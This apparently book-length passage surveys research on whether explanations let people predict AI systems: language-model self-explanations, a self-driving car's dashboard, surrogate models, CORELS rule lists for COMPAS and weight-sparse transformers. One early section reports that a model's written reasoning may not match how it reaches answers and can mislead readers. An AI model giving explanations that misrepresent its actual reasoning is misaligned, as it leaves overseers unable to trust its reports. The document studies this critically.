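A language model can explain itself in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than its weights. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to agree that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said it was not. The first explanation was sensible and factually sound, but it gave the reader a false belief about the model.

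The researchers turned this kind of example into a measurement with four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write related questions, such as the one about pork belly.
3. A person reads the original question, answer and explanation, then decides what answer they imply for each related question. If they imply none, the researchers drop that question.
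4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the person's.

Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the answer the explanation implies. If an explanation implies answers to six of ten related questions, and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83 per cent. A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions. If three questions form pairs with similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.3 and the generality is 0.7. An explanation about what all humans eat would usually have higher generality than one about pork, because it applies to a wider range of questions.

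The researchers tested two OpenAI models on yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and on choosing which of two replies people would prefer. Some explanations came before the answer, as a chain of reasoning, and others came after it.

| Precision | GPT-3.5, reasons first | GPT-3.5, reasons after | GPT-4, reasons first | GPT-4, reasons after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
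| Preferred replies | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

The researchers had expected reasons written before the answer to be more precise than reasons written after it, since the earlier reasons could influence the answer, but they found no clear difference. They suggest that the reasoning a model writes down may not match how it reaches its answer.

Precision was about 80 per cent on yes-or-no questions, but a well-informed person might have done nearly as well without seeing any explanation. The models got 75.9 per cent of the original questions right on average. If they did about as well on the related questions, that person could have matched them roughly three times in four by answering correctly. The researchers did not report a test without explanations, so how much the explanations added is unknown.

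Readers did rely on the explanations, however. When the researchers made a model argue for an answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. An explanation can therefore make people's predictions about a model more or less accurate.

People were also poor judges of which explanations would help. Their ratings of how factually correct and coherent an explanation was barely correlated with its precision (about 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match). Careless rating can't fully explain this, because different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at nearly 0.4. Developers often train language models to produce text that people approve of. This result suggests that such training won't necessarily make a model's explanations more useful for predicting it.

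### Explanations of longer answers

A person might guess a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, but not every word of a summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether points from an explanation turned up in later answers. If GPT-4 Turbo explained that a news summary should include the key event and any important quotations, its summary of another article that had both should include them. For medical questions, the explanation listed the patient's details and the advice that followed from them, so a new question with all the same details should lead to the same advice.

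About 81 per cent of the expected points appeared in the news summaries when the explanation came first, and 89 per cent when it came afterwards. For medical advice, the figures were 51 and 59 per cent. In a larger automated test that also included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, precision ranged from 66 to 93 per cent on news and from 46 to 66 per cent on medical advice. Companies have since released much stronger models, which may score differently.

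In Limpijankit and colleagues' experiment, student annotators checked lists of points against the new articles and summaries, but nobody made any predictions. The experiment therefore does not establish their conclusion that the explanations help users predict news summaries. Most people would expect a news summary to mention the key event anyway, so a model can score well with an explanation that adds nothing to what readers already expect.

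The medical scores may make the model look worse than it is. In the researchers' example, a person who has chest pain during exercise adds that he has started taking a high-caffeine supplement. Under the test, the advice should stay the same because all the original details are still there, but a good adviser would change it and tell him to stop taking the supplement. The scores are also rough because the program that split the explanations into points made mistakes in 43 per cent of the medical cases.

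In both studies the explanation came from a single exchange. A real user could ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether pork is hard to find everywhere in Morocco, and might then predict its answers better.

### Explanations from a self-driving car

People who rely on a machine in real time have to predict it quickly and may be in danger if they are wrong. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) studied this with an experienced safety driver in a real car, on a closed course and a private lot.

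The car's planner was a neural network that scored possible paths and chose the best. The researchers replaced its last layer with one that matched the scene to familiar categories, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist", and then scored the paths using only those categories. The dashboard showed how strongly each category applied. In simulation, the altered planner drove about as well as the original.

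In one test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. The dashboard indicated that the planner had detected a stopped vehicle, although there was none. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place. In another test, the car stopped near a passenger pick-up area, which the driver thought was the cause. The display indicated that nearby parked cars were the cause, and the car set off after the driver moved further from them. The explanations in the second test came from a variant that ran alongside the planner without influencing its decisions, so they are weaker evidence of why the car stopped.

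In the third test, which involved a cyclist, the car stopped safely every time, but the "Close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this and began switching to self-driving at lower speeds. Kenny and colleagues later found that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that separate safety rules had overruled it. The driver's caution was sensible, but a driver who used the display to predict whether the car would stop would have been wrong, because the display explained the planner's choices and the safety rules made the final decision.

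The researchers then showed videos of the three events to 120 people online. Half saw the car's explanations, and the rest saw a general statement that the car had learned from human drivers. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with the driver's original, mistaken belief was 3.37 in the first group and 5.46 in the second. This large difference shows only that people gave up a wrong belief when an explanation contradicted it, because they did not have to predict what the car would do next.

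### Simple substitutes for a complicated model

LIME explains one decision at a time. A developer can instead train a small model, such as a short list of rules, to imitate a complicated one across all cases. People can then simulate the small model by hand to predict the original's answers.

Suppose the bank replaces its loan rule with a large neural network and publishes a two-rule substitute that refuses anyone with more than four late payments and approves everyone else who has at least two years in work. The substitute agrees with the network on 95 per cent of 10,000 applicants. All the disagreements are about self-employed people, whom the network usually refuses.

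| Applicants | Number | Substitute agrees with network |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 9,400 | 9,400 (100%) |
| Self-employed | 600 | 100 (17%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 (95%) |

A broker whose clients are all employees could use the two rules for years without a mistake, but a broker for freelance designers would be wrong five times in six. Suppose the substitute approves 540 of the self-employed applicants and the network approves only 40 of those. A freelancer who expects a loan based on the published rules would then be refused 93 per cent of the time, and she could not tell this from the 95 per cent figure, even though that figure is true.

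Rudin argues that if a substitute for a model is wrong about a tenth of cases, people can't trust the substitute, and so can't trust the original model either. She adds that no explanation can match the original perfectly, because it would then be the original and nobody would need both. This goes slightly too far, since a shorter exact description could exist in principle.

Her more serious objection is that a substitute may match the original's outputs while using different facts. She thinks this happened when ProPublica fitted a weighted sum that included race to COMPAS scores, which may depend on age and criminal history but not on race. Such a substitute could be good at forward simulation, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in real defendants' records. It would fail at counterfactual simulation, because it would predict that changing only a defendant's race would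 change his score.

Páez defends very simple substitutes in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*. Scientists learn a great deal from models that are literally false, such as the ideal gas, whose molecules are infinitely small and never collide. He treats a substitute as a tool whose value depends on whether it helps a particular user work with the original model. Losing some accuracy can be worthwhile if the substitute is simple enough for a doctor or judge to use.

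Páez also accepts that many different substitutes can be equally accurate, and he takes this as a reason to judge them by their usefulness. But two substitutes that each agree with the network on 95 per cent of applicants could disagree with each other on up to 10 per cent, and the same person could get different advice about how to get a loan depending on which substitute was used.

Some of his examples also don't show enough to support his argument. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, which uses only age and past failures to appear in court and performs as well as a complicated model with 64 features. But two models can perform equally well without making the same decisions. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, they might agree on as few as 60 per cent of cases.

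In another of his examples, researchers extracted a decision tree from a complicated model of diabetes risk. People answered more questions about risky groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. This suggests that they could read the tree, but predicting the original model also depends on how often the tree agrees with it. If people read a yes-or-no substitute correctly 90 per cent of the time, the substitute agrees with the original 95 per cent of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, they will predict the original correctly about 86 per cent of the time. (This includes the few cases where the two errors cancel out.)

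In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) say they think simplified models can teach trained professionals to predict a complex system, provided the professionals know where the simplification fails. Engineers, for example, use Newton's physics every day because they know it fails only at extreme scales or when they need very high precision. Knowing such limits would meet part of Rudin's objection, but Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers in explainable AI seldom test or describe them.

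The bank could meet this condition with a one-sentence warning not to use the two rules for self-employed applicants. The substitute would then be right about everyone it covered. A third rule refusing all self-employed applicants would raise overall agreement to 99.6 per cent, though it would be wrong about the 40 whom the network approves. If the 500 errors had been scattered at random, no warning or extra rule could have fixed them.

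But someone has to find the group before writing that sentence, by comparing the substitute with the original on many cases. The bank can do this easily, but an outsider would need access to the network, which the bank may keep secret, and would need to know which applicants were self-employed.

Rudin is right about the defence attorney, who needs to know one client's score, so a rule that is usually correct isn't enough. A substitute for the model is easier to justify for someone who wants a rough idea of what the model does and can check the cases that matter. Even then, whoever publishes the substitute should report how often it agrees with the original model for each group of people.

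### Machine predictors in place of people

To save time and money, researchers sometimes have a language model make the predictions instead of people. For the preferred-reply task in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, GPT-4 read each explanation and inferred what the explained model would choose. The high precision figures for that task, including the 93 per cent, are therefore based on GPT-4's predictions.

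The researchers first checked whether GPT-4 agreed with human annotators, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. On yes-or-no questions, the average kappa was 0.504 between two people and 0.486 between GPT-4 and a person. On preferred replies, the figures were 0.265 and 0.296. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about as much as they agreed with each other, though agreement on the second task was low. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's judgements were less noisy than people's, in which case its score may be higher than people would have achieved.

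GPT-4 may also have had an advantage when predicting its own answers, because it could have guessed correctly by making the same choice itself, whatever the explanation said. This might partly explain why it did better with GPT-4's explanations than with GPT-3.5's. It can't be the whole reason, because human readers also found GPT-4's explanations more precise on the yes-or-no questions.

Limpijankit and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to check lists of points in their larger test, after finding that it agreed with the students about as closely as the students agreed with each other. This is a reasonable way to save labour. But neither the students nor GPT-4 Turbo attempted prediction, so the agreement is not evidence about it.

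A machine predictor measures whether an explanation contains information that a program can use, which can help researchers discard explanations that contain almost none. But a program can store and compare thousands of numbers, while some of the undergraduates who predicted film reviews found it hard to remember what they had learned from 16 examples. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* suggests training models to produce explanations that score well with machine predictors. Such training could favour explanations that only a machine can use, unless people also test them.

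A computer that has Mistral Large 4's parameters can predict the model's outputs by running it. If a test scored explanations by how well they let a computer predict those outputs, the parameters would therefore get a perfect score, even though no person could use them.

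## Building models small enough to simulate

A developer can train a model small enough for people to simulate, instead of explaining a large one. People then follow the model that makes the decisions, so nobody has to check whether an explanation or a substitute model matches it. A small model may be less accurate, and how much less depends on the task.

### Putting a price on complexity

A training program normally looks for the model that makes the fewest mistakes on its training data. This favours large models, because one more rule can usually fix a few more mistakes. To keep the model small, the developer charges a penalty for each rule, and the program minimises

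error + λ × number of rules,

where λ (lambda) is the penalty. The same method works for the number of features in a weighted sum or the number of leaves in a decision tree.

Suppose a bank can choose between a 3-rule model that misclassifies 12 per cent of applicants and a 30-rule model that misclassifies 10 per cent. The table shows their scores at three penalties, in percentage points. A lower score is better.

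| Penalty per rule | 3-rule model | 30-rule model | Program chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 30 rules |
| 0.05 | 12.15 | 11.5 | 30 rules |
| 0.1 | 12.3 | 13.0 | 3 rules |

The preferred model changes when 12 + 3λ = 10 + 30λ, which gives λ = 2/27, or about 0.074 points. Among 10,000 applicants, the larger model makes 200 fewer mistakes but needs 27 more rules, so each extra rule prevents about 7.4 mistakes on average. At a penalty of 0.1 points, a rule has to prevent more than 10 mistakes to be worth including.

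The right penalty depends on how many mistakes the bank will accept for a shorter model, so no calculation can determine it. Lage and colleagues warn that too heavy a penalty produces a model too simple to fit the data. Counting rules is also a crude measure of difficulty. A rule with ten conditions adds no more to the penalty than a rule with one, and the intermediate concepts that slowed people most in Lage and colleagues' experiments add nothing.

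### Rule lists, trees and points

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, a program that finds the list with the lowest score and proves that no other list scores lower. The proof covers only the training data and the conditions the program can choose from.

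Trying every list would take far too long. In one task, CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". There are about 1.8 million ways to put three of them in order and about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to order ten. But the program can discard most lists without completing them. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 points per rule and the best list so far scores 12.3. If the first five rules of another list already get 12 per cent of cases wrong, every list that begins with them will score at least 12.5, because later rules can't undo those mistakes. The program can skip all of those lists. CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about 10 minutes.

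Any rule list can be rewritten as a decision tree, and any tree as a rule list. Most programs that build trees are greedy, which means they pick the most useful question first and never reconsider it. This can fail when two questions are useful only together. Suppose the right answer is yes when exactly one of two conditions holds, and all four combinations are equally common. Asking about either condition alone splits the cases into two groups that are each half yes and half no, so a greedy program may not ask about either. A program that compares whole trees would find the tree with four leaves that gets every case right.

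Points systems use addition. Angelino and colleagues describe one that Goel and colleagues proposed to help New York police decide whether to frisk someone they have stopped. An officer adds 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge, and 1 for sights or sounds of criminal activity, then compares the total with a threshold. Someone with a suspicious bulge near sounds of criminal activity scores 2, which meets a threshold of 2 but not 3. Goel and colleagues started from a model with 7,705 variables, cut those to 98, kept the three with the largest weights, and rounded those weights to whole numbers.

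Rounding makes the sum easy but leaves few thresholds to choose from. In a test on 325,800 police stops, a threshold of 1 flagged over 30 per cent of people, while a threshold of 2 found less than a quarter of the weapons, and there was no option in between. The lists from CORELS found at least 40 per cent of the weapons while flagging well under 25 per cent of people. One list had only two rules, which predicted a weapon if the officer reported a suspicious object or the stop took place in the transit system.

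### A three-rule replacement for COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues also used CORELS to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would face a new charge within two years. They trained and tested it ten times on different splits of the data. This list is typical of the results:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three past crimes, predict yes.
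3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three past crimes, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The first rule does not apply to a 22-year-old woman with two past crimes, but the second does, so the prediction is yes. If she were 26, none of the first three rules would apply and the prediction would be no. Anyone can do this in a few seconds, and most people could memorise the list.

Simulating the list also reveals some odd results. A man with no record gets a yes at 20 and a no on his 21st birthday. A woman with three past crimes gets a no at 20, a yes at 21 and a no again at 23. A defence attorney who noticed this could ask the court why her client's risk should rise for only two years. The paper's opening example misprints the age range in the second rule as 21 to 23, which does not fit the age groups the researchers used, but a reader can easily see that the difference affects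 only 23-year-olds with two or three past crimes.

Eric Loomis, whose COMPAS assessment recorded 12 arrests, could not find out how much one arrest affected his score. If his arrests counted as past crimes, this list would predict yes whatever his age, even if the true number were 11.

The lists were correct for 66.5 per cent of defendants on average, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS. The data covered 6,907 people, so this is a difference of about 35 people and could easily be due to chance. Both methods were only about 12 points more accurate than always predicting no, which would have been correct about 54 per cent of the time.

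The comparison was not entirely even. CORELS learned from people in the same county as those it was tested on, whereas Northpointe sold COMPAS to courts in other states too. The researchers also converted COMPAS's ten-point scale to a yes-or-no prediction by counting every score of 5 or more as a yes, which discarded the difference a judge would see between a 5 and a 10. The result is good evidence that a court would lose little by using the list for yes-or-no predictions, but weaker evidence that the list could replace the full scale.

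The list does not use race, but it had much the same racial disparities as ProPublica found in COMPAS. CORELS left race out of its best lists even when it was available. Angelino and colleagues point out that black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. People may disagree about whether a court should use age and criminal history, but they can at least see that these factors produce the disparities.

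A short list also leaves less room for error in the inputs. COMPAS needs answers to over 130 questions, many of them hard to verify, whereas the list needs only age, sex and number of past crimes. However, publishing a model does not prevent clerical mistakes. Angelino and colleagues report that officials in serious criminal cases have miscalculated another published risk score, which has only nine factors.

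### Whether accurate simple models usually exist

Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, thinks people are too quick to assume that a simple model must be less accurate. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or income, complicated models often do no better than simple ones. She adds that a simple model can end up more accurate, because analysts who understand its mistakes can improve the data and retrain it.

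For many datasets, a huge number of different models are almost equally accurate. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. She argues that if the set is large, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand.

This makes a simple model more likely but does not guarantee one. Slightly changing each parameter of a million-parameter neural network can produce endless others that are almost as accurate, but they all take just as long to calculate. Rudin's argument is more convincing when the set of accurate models includes different kinds. That seems true of the Broward County data, since Angelino and colleagues tried eight other training methods, including random forests (collections of many trees), and found no significant differences in accuracy.

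The data may also explain why no model did better. Whether someone faces a new charge depends on many things that court records don't contain, such as whether he finds a job or the police catch him. If the records hold only a little useful information, three rules may capture most of it. Simple models may therefore match complicated ones most often on problems where no model is very accurate.

When there are many good models, they can disagree about the same person. In about three of the ten training runs, CORELS added a fourth rule, which predicted yes for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three past crimes. For a 24-year-old with two past crimes, the shorter list would predict no and the longer one yes. Both lists are easy to simulate and fit the data about equally well, so the court has little reason to prefer either on accuracy.

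The case for simple models is much weaker for images, speech and language, because each input has no plain meaning by itself. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A rule about the brightness of one pixel can't recognise a cat, since the cat may be somewhere else in the next picture. A second of recorded speech may contain 16,000 measurements, and nearly all of them change when a different person says the same word. A neural network could detect ears and whiskers and pass them to a short list of rules, but a person could then simulate only the last step, as with the Atari agents.

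Rudin does not claim that every task can be solved with three rules. For images, she favours neural networks designed to show which familiar examples they compare a picture with. Such a network may be easier to understand than an ordinary one, but nobody could calculate its output by hand.

Even where a short list exists, its extra mistakes may be unacceptable. If a model that reads medical scans became two percentage points less accurate, it would make 20,000 more mistakes in a million scans. A hospital might reasonably prefer the more accurate model and have specialists check its results. CORELS can help with this choice because it finds the best possible list for the training data. If even that list does badly, the developer knows that the available rules are inadequate and that searching longer would not help.

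### Neural networks with most connections removed

Nobody has found a short list of rules that can write a paragraph, so some researchers have tried to make the networks behind language models easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers, the type of network that most language models use, in which nearly every weight is zero. Setting a weight to zero effectively removes a connection.

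The training program limited the number of connections directly instead of penalizing each one. After each training step, it kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It began with every weight in use and usually tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The researchers trained the networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, another program searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do it with every other part fixed at its average value. The search minimised the error on the task plus a penalty for the circuit's size. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

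One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections and works in two steps:

1. One signal marks where the quotation opens. A second signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text is about to end, the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from that position. A positive value produces a double mark and a negative value produces a single one.

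Another circuit, with four connections, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. With ten tokens, a simple list has one opening bracket and an average of 0.1, while a list inside another list has two and an average of 0.2. The network gets both right. But if a longer inner list brings the total to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the network produces only one closing bracket.

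Gao and colleagues used their understanding of this circuit to correctly predict that long lists would cause the whole network to make a mistake. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary networks of similar ability. The researchers also correctly predicted that an extra opening bracket in an earlier comment would cause the opposite mistake. These predictions count as counterfactual simulation, but they came from experts who had spent about a day on each circuit and had chosen three circuits that looked simple.

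### What the sparse networks lose

For a network of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions, because training has more connections to choose from. But Gao and colleagues estimate that their networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to use.

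Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits simple in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. A survey published a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also trained sparse networks alongside ordinary ones, with connecting layers that translate between the two, so that people could study the sparse version instead. In an early test, changing the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark changed the ordinary network's answer too.

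Tracing a circuit is much easier than simulating the network that contains it. The circuit for quotation marks only chooses between two answers, while the whole network chooses from 2,048 tokens. A person doing one operation a second would need about 230 days to compute a single token for a network with 10 million nonzero weights, at two operations per weight. A network with 50,000 nonzero weights would take about 28 hours per token, which is possible but hardly practical.

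The circuits may not show what the network normally does. Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the network's true computations. This could happen if the search finds a small part that can do the task alone but works differently when the rest of the network is running. However, Gao and colleagues showed that removing a circuit badly damages performance on its task, though they accept that their tests are imperfect.

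In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. For example, one weight mattered at the words "import" and "from". They then tested each rule on new text. Rules passed the strictest test for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's network and 9.6 per cent in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5 per cent or less in two ordinary networks.

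These percentages depend on the method. With a less strict test, the choice of language model changed some results by up to about 30 percentage points, although the sparse networks always scored higher. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it does, so even a complete set would not be enough to calculate an output.

Another approach keeps the weights but limits how many neurons (the network's basic units) can be active. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer network on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in the main part of each layer to be active at once. After the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network gives "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. Eleven neurons are enough to reproduce 95 per cent of that probability. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons met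 the same standard.

Making this network simpler also made it larger, since that part of each layer had to be eight times as wide to predict text as well as an ordinary network. Having few active neurons saves a person little work, because she must calculate all 8,192 in each layer to find the eight strongest. Each neuron takes 256 multiplications, so the five layers need about 10.5 million, which would take about four months at one a second.

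None of these teams appears to have tested whether other people can predict what a sparse network will do. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe what individual neurons respond to, then use the descriptions to recognise new examples. It was right 87 per cent of the time for neurons in the sparse network and 61 per cent for those in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. But recognising what activates one neuron differs from predicting the network's next word. A direct test would be fairly easy to run with the bracket circuit. Researchers could show its diagram to half a group of programmers, give the other half only examples of the network's answers, and ask everyone which new lists the network will close wrongly.
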